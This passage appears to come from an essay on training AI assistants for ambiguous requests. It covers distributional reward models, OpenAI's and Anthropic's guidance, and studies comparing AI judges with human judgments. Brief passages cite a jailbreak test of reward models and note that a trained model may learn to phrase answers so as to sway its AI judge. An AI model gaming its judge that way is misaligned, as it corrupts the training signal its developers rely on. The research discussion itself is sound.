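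P(A preferred to B) = Φ[ (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ]

Φ, the cumulative standard normal curve, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction moves towards certainty as the gap in means grows, and back towards 50% as the spread grows. A more flexible version gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In both versions, the spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it should remain however much data the developer collects. With the values in the email example, an ideal model of this kind would give the light trim a spread of 0.43 and the three-sentence version a spread of 0.19.

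Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half they had chosen the more harmless one. The reward model was not given the standard used for each pair. This matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, because the harmful answer often looks more helpful than a refusal. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often its scores matched people's judgments about which of two answers to an ordinary request was more helpful.

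| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

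The cautious versions judge an answer by a score near the bottom of its range, one that it should exceed in 99% of hidden contexts. This is close to the worst-case rule. In the more flexible version, cautious scoring cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The ranges alone did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model, so the benefit came from how the researchers used the disagreement they found.

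The method also detected that something was missing. In the mean-and-spread version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, but 53% when it covered both standards. A developer who saw a figure as low as 53% could check which prompts were dividing people.

The experiment tested reward models but did not train an assistant with them. Its data was split evenly between two quite different standards, which are probably easier to detect than three opinions about the length of an email. The method also cannot detect differences between requesters if the labels never disagree. If a judge always applies the same reading to synthetic prompts, the method will produce narrow ranges for every answer, however much real users would have differed. Developers using synthetic prompts would therefore need a judge that takes the perspective of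 different requesters in different comparisons.

The Borda count also lets some real raters gain by misreporting what they like. If 30 of the 55 people who want a light trim claimed to prefer one line to three sentences, the total for three sentences would fall from 1.25 to 0.95 and the light trim would win with 1.10. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that limits such manipulation. It fits a separate model to each rater's choices and takes the median. Imagined requesters have no stake in the outcome, so synthetic prompts make this problem easier.

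### The case for keeping one typical requester

Defenders of a single default can first argue that it makes the assistant predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Defaults let people anticipate what the assistant will do without writing detailed instructions each time. The 2025 *Model Spec* adds that working everything out from general principles during a conversation is impractical for the model and would make its behavior less predictable.

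Using a single reading also takes fewer judgments and is easy to check. A judge scoring eight answers to each of 30,000 prompts makes 240,000 judgments. With three intents per prompt, it makes 720,000 and also has to come up with the intents. Anyone can tell whether a reply is a light trim, but to check a score of 0.68 for the three-sentence version, they would have to agree with three probabilities and three values. Comparing all the answers takes nine values.

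A developer using synthetic prompts would have to invent all of these numbers, and small changes to them can change the result. The expected-value rule favors the light trim again if 61% of senders want one, or if those senders value three sentences at 0.45 instead of 0.6. An AI judge can't reasonably be expected to know either figure that precisely. On this view, the distributional target is still a guess, only presented as a measurement.

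The predictability argument is sound, but it doesn't favor designing for the most likely intent. A developer can use expected value to choose a default of three sentences once, train the assistant to follow it, and tell everyone. Users can learn that default as easily as any other. Predictability does rule out an assistant that recalculates expected value for every message and gives different people different answers for reasons they can't see.

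The complaint about invented numbers applies to both rules. The likeliest-intent rule needs fewer of them, but it can be more sensitive to the ones it needs. Among the team-chat users in the earlier calculation, 22% wanted a light trim, 30% three sentences and 48% one line. For these users, the likeliest-intent rule switches from the light trim to one line. The expected value of three sentences falls only from 0.68 to 0.67, which is still the best, ahead of 0.60 for one line and 0.31 for the light trim. So a developer who trained for the likeliest intent on the wrong population would end up with an answer worth 0.31, while one who trained for expected value would still have the best answer.

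This holds only when a decent compromise exists. But it does suggest that rough numbers are good enough when two answers have nearly the same expected value, since picking the wrong one does little harm, or when one answer is best under every plausible set of numbers. When neither is true and a mistake could do serious harm, the numbers are too rough to justify a confident choice, and the assistant should ask.

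### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The 2025 *Model Spec* contains a standard very close to that of a reasonable requester. When instructions are ambiguous, the assistant should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid asking trivial questions. The phrase combines "average" and "reasonable", which contract law treats as separate ideas, and it doesn't specify how to choose when average, reasonable people disagree.

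Other parts of the same document are closer to a distributional target. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where possible, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. When an assistant is taking actions and is still unsure about the user's priorities, it should make reasonable assumptions but keep the result acceptable across plausible scenarios. This is a mild form of the worst-case rule. Overall, the document starts from one typical requester and adds more caution as mistakes become harder to undo.

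OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that it is now founded on faithfulness to human intent, which requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of following their words literally. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* says the model should address every plausible interpretation of an ambiguous question where it can. The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. Such a model could follow the likeliest-intent rule perfectly without the user knowing that it had made a choice.

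OpenAI's remedy is for the model to show its guess. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model can use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. An assistant that shortens an email could add that it kept all the details and can cut further. Showing the assumption makes it easier to correct, and a single best guess works well when correction is easy.

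The new examples also show more precisely when the model should ask. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model should check with them once and order it if they confirm. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, because the earlier instruction was plainly about something else. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The user's unstated intent matters here because ignoring it could be so harmful.

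OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style at the same time. According to Infobae, the company now holds that the form of an answer should suit each user, as judged from feedback and context. If a user has a long history of asking for one-line summaries, the assistant may no longer need a general default for "shorter". A synthetic prompt has no such history unless the generator writes one, so training on bare requests mostly teaches the assistant how to answer users it knows nothing about.

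In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, and to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but Anthropic also says that needless questions during simple tasks make an assistant annoying.

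In one of the constitution's examples, a business has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The business may have wanted English regardless of the customer's language, or it may have wanted formality and not thought about French speakers. If nothing else settles the question, Claude might reply formally in both languages, which doubles the length but satisfies either intent. An assistant could similarly offer two lengths of the email, though few people would want to read three versions of every message they asked it to shorten.

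The constitution's clearest statement of why Claude should consider a range of requesters is in its section on avoiding harm. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Claude should probably answer, because most of them are curious or concerned about safety, the information is easy to find, and the few with bad intentions would gain little from it. Anthropic says that because so many people send Claude messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others, but it can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because they could do so little harm with the answer.

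This is the expected-value rule with very unequal values. A rare intent can outweigh all the others if the harm is large enough, which can't happen under the rule of choosing the most likely intent. Anthropic presents the exercise as useful for deciding how to respond in a given context, and the reasoning isn't limited to dangerous requests. For example, if 1,000 people send "Make this email shorter", the light trim produces a total value of 625 and the three-sentence version produces 680.

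The constitution therefore supports two different verdicts on the email. A judge that looks for the most plausible interpretation would reward the light trim, while one that imagines 1,000 senders would reward the three-sentence version. Anthropic uses Claude to rank responses in training, so the difference could affect what later models learn. Telling Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity doesn't settle the matter. A request that divides people 55 to 25 to 20 is ambiguous, but asking is worthwhile only if answering the question is little trouble for them.

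## Can an AI judge reproduce ordinary judgments of reasonableness?

Every rule for choosing an answer depends on an estimate of what people mean. The likeliest-intent rule uses the most common reading of a request, and the expected-value rule also uses how common the other readings are. In training, an AI judge has to supply these estimates. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on legal questions, because courts already ask what a reasonable person would think and researchers can ask the public the same questions.

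### Asking the public what a contract means

Surveys can show how people interpret contracts, though Hoffman doubted that courts would ever use them for that purpose. *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) tests its survey method on five real disputes.

*How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a plane that crashed in international waters on its way from New York to Puerto Rico. The insurance covered only losses within the United States and its territories, Canada or Mexico. An appeals court ruled that the insurer had to pay. Of 1,000 people surveyed, 51% thought the crash was probably or definitely not covered, and 26% thought it was. Ben-Shahar and colleagues count this as a clear win for the insurer.

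Another case was closer. Rebecca Moore's neighbors paid her to look after their son, who was hurt while she was cooking for him and her own child. Her home insurance excluded injuries from "business pursuits" unless they came from activities that ordinarily go with nonbusiness ones. In the survey, 47% thought the injury was not covered and 34% thought it was. Among other people, who read a simpler clause without the exception, the figures were 58% and 28%.

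A survey therefore shows both the leading interpretation and the share of people who hold it. A developer with a single-requester target could record only that most people with an opinion sided with Moore's insurer, but one with a distributional target would also need to know that a third of the sample disagreed.

US Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the best way to settle ordinary meaning would be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary speakers of English". Courts rarely do this, and developers with tens of thousands of synthetic prompts have even more reason to want a cheaper method. Several judges and legal scholars have proposed asking a language model instead.

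### The same claim in nine wordings

In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom reasoned that models are trained on so much writing, from novels to comment threads, that they can predict how ordinary people use words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how another judge, Joshua Deahl, tested what counts as common knowledge by asking ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

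Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that lawyers may rely on chatbots in ways the chatbots' design doesn't justify. They made small edits to Newsom's questions and got the opposite answers. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, tested sensitivity to wording on a larger scale by having a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. The verdicts varied considerably, although some paraphrases changed the wording quite a lot.

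In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance claims based on real policies. They asked about each claim in nine ways, changing only the final question and keeping the facts and contract wording fixed. For example, they asked whether the claim was covered, "yes or no" and then "no or yes", whether the model agreed that it was covered, and whether the model disagreed that it was not. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a claim produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 claims when asked the plainest question.

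That makes the best model look worse than it was. The question with the double negative is hard for people too, and most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims, but under all nine for only five.

Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with an earlier survey in which about 30 people had judged each claim. With the plainest version of the question, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to "yes" and "no" explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered, the best result for any model. With a cutoff chosen to suit it, GPT-4 predicted the majority view for 83% of the claims, while always answering "covered" would have been right for 61%.

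Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. In one claim, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues discuss another study, in which Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from decided cases. He concluded that models can follow the public consensus at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should still hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when its answers are uncertain.

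Developers can tolerate some mistakes in training data, and even InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many prompts, but an AI judge's mistakes may not be random. Developers usually give the judge the same instructions for every prompt, so if the wording makes the judge more lenient, it will be more lenient throughout. Averaging its judgments over several wordings would help, but the model being trained may still learn to phrase its answers in ways that sway the judge.

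Newer models give more consistent verdicts. Petersen and colleagues followed up the insurance study with GPT-5 and newly collected human judgments. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly consistent across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but its verdicts still didn't correlate well with people's. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) criticizes experiments that use models as interpreters for giving "brittle and arbitrary" results. Reasoning may largely fix the brittleness, but it doesn't ensure that a model's verdicts match the public's.

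### Knowing what matters but not how much

The law professor Yonathan Arbel is more optimistic. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tests whether models have learned how ordinary people reason or only what legal texts say. Asking a model whether anyone could have taken Pepsi's offer of a fighter jet seriously wouldn't test this, because the case is probably in its training data. Showing it two versions of a new story side by side wouldn't work either, because it might infer that the researcher expected different answers.

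Arbel started a new session for every story. Sessions have no memory of each other, so each one can serve as a separate participant in an experiment. Arbel changed one detail of the story between sessions and compared the average answers. This shows whether the detail shifts models' answers in the same direction as people's, even if a model's 6 out of 10 doesn't mean the same as a person's.

In the main version, the model also played an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democrat. Arbel repeated three published studies this way, using up to eight models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. He collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

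In the first study, originally by Christopher Jaeger, people read about accidents that somebody might have prevented by taking a precaution, and rated how negligent that person had been. Jaeger varied how many other people take the precaution and whether it was worth its cost.

The second, by Roseanna Sommers, was about consent. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. Participants rated how much the lie mattered to the customer and how fully the customer had consented to the purchase.

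| What changed in the story | What participants rated | Change for people | Change for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence, 21-point scale | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution was worth its cost | Negligence, 21-point scale | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| The lie was about the points, not the item | How much it mattered, 1 to 7 | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie was about the points, not the item | Consent, 1 to 7 | +1.04 | +0.35 |

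All four changes went in the same direction for models as for people. Recall of legal texts doesn't easily explain this, because those texts generally say the opposite. They treat common practice as only evidence of what is reasonable, and give more weight to whether a precaution was worth its cost. They also say that a lie undermines consent more if it matters more to the victim. People thought the lie about the points mattered more, but also that the customer had consented more, and seven of the eight models reproduced each of these judgments.

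The models were much less accurate about the sizes of the effects. People gave common practice about 4.5 times as much weight as cost, and the cost effect could have been due to chance. Models gave common practice only 2.2 times as much weight as cost. They also rated consent lower in every case. Their average rating for the lie about the points was 2.4 out of 7, lower than the 3.7 that people gave for the lie about the item.

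The third study is closest to contract interpretation. In a survey by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a customer is told that there are no fees but later finds a $2.99 charge on every payment, which the fine print allows. Laypeople and people with legal training from Harvard and Yale rated how far the customer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Laypeople rated enforcement highest, followed by consent and then fairness.

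All eight of Arbel's models put the three ratings in the same order. Each model produced three averages, and 23 of the 24 were within one standard deviation of the lay average. Overall, five models were closer to the laypeople and three were closer to the legally trained group.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The legally trained group put the ratings in the same order as the laypeople, so the order doesn't show whose views the models share. One standard deviation is also a generous margin, because people's ratings vary widely on a seven-point scale. A split of five to three could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Giving the models personas moved six of the eight closer to the laypeople, though on average they still rated the fee less fair than laypeople did.

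Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters. That would be enough for choosing the clearer of two warning labels, but training constantly involves trade-offs between qualities. Suppose, borrowing the negligence figures, that people think keeping the friendly tone of an email is worth 5 points and each sentence cut is worth 1.1, while an AI judge assigns them 9.7 and 4.4. One draft keeps the tone, and another loses it but is three sentences shorter. People prefer the draft that keeps the tone, by 5 points to 3.3. The judge scores the shorter one higher, by 13.2 to 9.7, even though it correctly gives tone more weight than any single cut.

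Personas don't reliably fix this. In the negligence study, they brought the models' sensitivity to cost closer to people's but slightly increased their already exaggerated response to common practice. Mistral Medium came closest to people in the negligence study and Grok-4-Fast in the consent study, so a developer can't assume that a judge that does well on one kind of question will do well on another.

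### Twenty-six models and 500 people

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people directly for amounts. Their 25 questions included how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, how long a store's customer has to return a product, and how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them. About half the people gave the amount they thought legally reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. The researchers put the "reasonable" questions to 26 models released in 2024 and 2025, 20 times each, and told them to give only a number.

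They judge that the models did fairly well, since the models' typical answers mostly fell within the range of human ones. No test could distinguish the models' answers from people's on building delays and inappropriate comments, but the differences on other questions were clear. The table gives the median answer and the spread, which is the distance from the median within which half the answers fall.

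| Question | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant for removal | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for trial | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 | 10 |

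Patel and colleagues say that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from the human one. That seems generous for detention, where a randomly chosen model answer is longer than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. They also see a possible tilt towards governments and companies, since the models accepted longer waits for trial and let employers restrict former staff for 12 months instead of 6. But they did not design the questions to measure this, and some results go the other way. For example, the models generally gave a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate in a city park.

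Some of these answers may come from legal rules. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and several states treat 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. The models almost always answered the landlord question with 24 hours. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule, though they doubt the models had seen answers to most of the questions in training. Patel and colleagues asked for amounts and did not vary the facts, so their experiments, unlike Arbel's, can't separate a judgment of what is reasonable from a remembered rule.

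### How far the answers spread

The models' answers differed from people's more in their spread than in their typical values. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the overall distribution differed on 23. The models' tendency to give higher or lower numbers than people was significant on 19 questions but very strong on only four.

The models' answers were closer together than people's in most cases. At least half of them priced the park permit at exactly $50, while people's answers had a spread of $75. For unexpected costs on a $10,000 building contract, the models' spread was zero and people's was $500. But the models' answers had a wider spread than people's on at least five questions, including detention and how far a used car's true mileage could differ from its odometer.

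These figures combine answers from 26 models, but a developer usually trains with one judge, whose answers can vary only between attempts. On a question where the models disagree with each other, a single judge would therefore tend to give even less varied answers than the published figures suggest.

On the other hand, people's answers may vary more than their considered opinions do. Participants took an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds to answer all 25 questions and fill in a form about themselves, or about 16 seconds a question. Some probably guessed, and few can have thought hard about questions such as how long the police should be able to track a suspect's car. The researchers removed the most extreme answers, but careless answers can also fall within the normal range. An AI judge should reproduce real disagreement but not this noise, and the survey can't separate the two.

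Patel and colleagues also compared the models with different groups of people by treating each set of 25 answers as a profile and measuring how similar the profiles were. A score of 1 means the same pattern.

| Comparison | Similarity to models | Similarity to models | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.702 (men) | 0.695 (women) | 0.10 |
| White and non-white | 0.702 (white) | 0.686 (non-white) | 0.22 |
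| Aged 45 and over, and 18 to 44 | 0.706 (older) | 0.691 (younger) | 0.20 |
| With and without a bachelor's degree | 0.706 (with) | 0.687 (without) | 0.25 |

The models were closer to men, white people, older people and graduates in every comparison, but the differences in this sample were modest. Education showed the largest difference, yet a randomly chosen graduate profile would be closer to the models than a randomly chosen non-graduate profile only about 57% of the time. A male profile would be closer than a female one about 53% of the time. The differences are highly statistically significant, partly because the researchers compared thousands of simulated profiles, which they built by combining answers from different people.

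The groups mostly agreed on individual questions. Graduates gave higher figures for lawyers' hourly fees, and every family of models was closer to them than to people with less education. Men gave higher interest rates for a loan, and four of the families were closer to men. Men also gave higher prices for the park permit, the only other clear difference, but the models weren't reliably closer to either sex. A small bias would rarely change which answer wins on a single prompt, but a judge that applies it to every prompt would keep pushing an assistant in the same direction.

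### What each training target needs from a judge

A judge that always gives the same answer can work well for a single-requester target, as long as that answer is the typical one. If most people think 24 hours is reasonable notice, the developer loses nothing when the judge gives that answer every time, and gains a consistent signal. An atypical answer, such as 90 days for detention, would be a problem because repeating the question would only make the developer more confident in it.

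A distributional target also requires the proportion of senders who want each version. Suppose 55% of senders really do want a light trim, 25% want three sentences and 20% want one line. The developer tries to estimate these shares by asking a judge 20 times what "shorter" means. If all 20 answers are "a light trim", the developer will conclude that everybody wants one. The trim then appears to be worth 1 and the three-sentence version 0.6, so training rewards the trim, even though the three-sentence version is better under the real shares.

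A less uniform judge can cause the same mistake. Turning a 55% majority into a 65% one is enough, because the light trim wins at about 61%. A distributional target that developers wrote to consider everyone can therefore become, in practice, a rule that follows the most likely intent.

To measure disagreement, a developer could ask the judge how many of 100 senders would want each version of the email and use that estimate directly, instead of relying on how much the judge's own answers vary. Patel and colleagues asked each model for its own estimate of a reasonable amount, not for the range of amounts people would give. A person asked how much notice a landlord should give would also name one figure, but might still know that others would say 12 hours or 48.

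The insurance research gives some reason to think an AI judge could reproduce ordinary judgments of reasonableness, but its estimates would need checking. GPT-4's probabilities followed the level of agreement among people to some extent, though wording affected them a lot. In the earlier study that supplied the 138 claims, InstructGPT overestimated how much people agreed, and showing it a few worked examples reduced the problem. Developers could similarly give a judge some real survey results, such as the 47% to 34% split over Moore's insurance, before asking it to estimate others. The examples would need to include both close splits and clear majorities, or the judge might learn to predict agreement on every question.

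### From legal questions to replies

None of these experiments had models grade replies to requests. To judge the email, a model has to work out what the sender probably wanted and how well the draft provides it. It could correctly choose three sentences as the typical length and still miss that the draft leaves out the meeting date. A legal question answered with a number or a "yes" tests only part of this task.

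The insurance experiments bear most directly on requests because they asked how people would understand certain words in a particular situation. Deciding whether a GPS unit counts as a car "accessory" is fairly similar to deciding whether a one-line summary counts as a shortened email. Arbel's negligence and consent studies tested the broader skill of noticing which details people care about, which is also useful to a judge. The amounts in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* are less relevant because there is no law on the length of a shortened email for a model to recall. For that kind of request, the judge is more likely to rely on stylistic habits from its own training.

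When a court wants to know how ordinary consumers would understand a clause, the opinion of a representative sample comes close to being the answer, but a sample of bystanders can only estimate what someone wanted when they asked an assistant for a shorter email. An AI judge that predicted those bystanders perfectly could still disagree with the people who send such requests, so developers have to measure agreement with users separately.

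Arbel recommends that courts use models to check a judge's intuition, somewhat as they would use a dictionary, and leave the decision to a person. Both sides should know which model the court used and how it asked the question, so that they can challenge the result. In training, the AI judge's verdict usually goes straight into the reward, often hundreds of thousands of times, without anyone to challenge it.

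The judges that developers use, such as Qwen3 32B for *Olmo 3*, may also be weaker than the best models available. In the insurance study, only GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter model explained more than half of the variation in people's views. Qwen3 is newer than those models, so it might do well despite its size, but a leading model's good results don't establish that. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and today's best could well do better.

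Developers can check the judge's estimates against surveys, which have become fairly cheap. Patel and colleagues paid their participants an average of $12.57 an hour. At that rate, asking 30 people about each of 1,000 synthetic prompts would cost about $12,600 plus the survey company's fees, if each answer took two minutes. Thirty answers would give only a rough idea of how people divide on any one prompt, but the answers to all 1,000 prompts would be enough to show whether the judge regularly treats the most common reading as the only one.

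## Do AI judges prefer what real users want?

A survey can show whether an AI judge reads a request as most people would, but the people who answer the survey have no email to shorten. Researchers who want to know whether a judge is right about real requests can compare its verdicts with any of four things:

- the opinions of outside raters, who read the request and the answers but have no use for them;
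- the opinion of the person who asked;
- what that person did next, such as sending the shortened email unchanged;
- whether the answer achieved its purpose, such as getting the recipient to the right door.

An outside rater's opinion, the user's opinion, the user's behavior and the eventual outcome can all differ for a single email. The rater may admire a three-sentence version. The sender may find it curt but send it anyway because it is late, and the recipient may walk to the side entrance because the email no longer says it is locked. A report that an AI judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little until we know which humans were asked, and what they were asked.

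### How much agreement is possible

Two raters who each approve of 80% of answers will agree on 68% of them even if they decide at random. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters actually agree on 84% of answers, kappa is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

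People disagree with one another, so an AI judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compares GPT-5.4's verdicts with the majority vote of human annotators. The verdicts were too generous at first, and adding one sentence telling the model to be conservative raised agreement (kappa) from 0.40 to 0.48. That is about two-thirds of the 0.724 that expert annotators reached with each other. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, or 82% of the expert level.

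Agreement between experts is a sensible ceiling for a judge that stands in for experts, but the ceiling for a judge that stands in for users depends on how consistently users agree with themselves. Suppose that 10% of the time, through haste or inattention, someone choosing between two versions of an email picks the one they like less. If asked twice, they would give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that always picked the version they prefer would match their answer 90% of the time, so the ceiling would be 90%.

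The ceiling is even lower for a judge that sees only the request. In the earlier example, 55% of senders prefer the light trim to the three-sentence version, and 45% prefer the three-sentence version. Allowing for the same slips, a judge that always picks the trim would match 54% of the senders' choices, and no judge could do better from the request alone. The same 54% would be a very poor score on a request where everyone wants the same thing.

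### Agreement with outside raters

AI judges can agree fairly well with outside raters. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two AI judges scored how far emotional support replies soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed what the user had said. Their agreement with the average of two experts' scores, measured by kappa, was between 0.63 and 0.72. The experts' kappa with each other ranged from 0.80 for soothing to 0.40 for endorsing. These figures don't show that the judges are better than the experts, because averaging two people's scores removes some of each person's quirks and makes the result easier to match.

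Agreement was lower in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), whose setup is closer to how judges are used in training. Three experts compared answers in each of 100 samples. The majority vote of three AI judges matched the experts' majority 69% of the time (kappa 0.30), and Claude Sonnet 4 alone matched it 50% of the time. The judges did better on whether an answer addressed the requirements (78–84%) than on whether its execution was clear (50–66%). When the task is to shorten an email, the only firm requirement is that the result be shorter, and the rest of the evaluation is closer to judging execution.

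Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight AI judges from different companies. Five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with one another more than with the other three. A majority vote of all eight was less accurate than Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on people's preferences. A vote can't correct mistakes that most of the judges share, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

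### Outside raters and the people who asked

Search researchers had already measured how well outsiders can tell whether a user is satisfied. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 people brought their own questions to a chat service where 25 other people played the search assistant. The users rated each reply and each whole conversation from 0 to 4. Three outsiders then rated the same material, trying to take the user's point of view.

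The outsiders' median rating matched the user's exactly for 33% of conversations and 39% of replies. Much of the mismatch was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging those two grades raised the figures to 62% and 68%. The outsiders agreed with users more often on comparisons than on exact ratings. When a user had rated one conversation above another, they favored the same one 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the outsiders' ratings.

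Chu and colleagues also had the outsiders reconsider their ratings, first alone, then after seeing one another's, and finally in a meeting. The outsiders' agreement with one another on whole conversations rose from a kappa of −0.13, which is worse than chance, to 0.96, but their exact agreement with users rose only from 33% to 35%. Pooling AI judges carries the same risk of producing a consensus that is not much closer to what users felt.

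Length was the most common reason for large disagreements. In 33 conversations, the user and the outsiders were at least two grades apart, and the user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Eight of those users thought the replies were too short, three thought they were too long, and eight gave no reason. An outsider can't easily tell how long a reply the user needed or had the patience to read.

This study comes closest to measuring how consistent users are, though none in this section had users rate the same answer twice. It tested how well ratings of individual replies predict which of two conversations a user would rate higher. The user's own ratings of the replies predicted this correctly 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for outsiders' ratings. So careless rating by users probably explains only a small part of the gap.

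The gap also appears in ordinary conversation with a chatbot. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) had crowd workers talk to GPT-4o or a Llama model, either about an emotional experience or about a topic such as the piano. The workers rated how much they liked each conversation, and three outsiders rated 96 of the conversations as if they had been the user. The correlation between the workers' and outsiders' ratings was 0.14 for emotional conversations, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small, and 0.35 for the others.

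The outsiders in that study also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well their average rating could match anyone's. When GPT-4o scored how similar the user's and the chatbot's styles were, its scores mostly tracked the outsiders' ratings more closely than the users'. In the conversations about topics, for example, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with how much outsiders liked the conversation and 0.27 with how much users did. One would expect this, because a model that reads a finished transcript is in the same position as the outsiders.

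### Judges and the people who asked

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared AI judges' scores with users' own ratings of 6,474 replies. The 90 Chinese users were planning recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study, and rated the replies they received from 1 to 5. Scores from judges given no information about the user correlated with that user's ratings at between 0.13 and 0.21. For a judge given a summary of how the user had rated earlier conversations, the correlation was 0.36.

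Those figures are low partly because some people give higher marks than others. Reusing the score that the same user gave in an earlier, similar exchange produced a correlation of 0.33 without assessing the new reply. In a preference pair, a user's generosity cancels out because the same user scores both answers. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 might therefore still choose the right answer in most pairs, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. All the judges in their main comparison also ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. With the same kind of summary, GPT-5.4-mini reached a correlation of 0.42 on a subset of 20 users.

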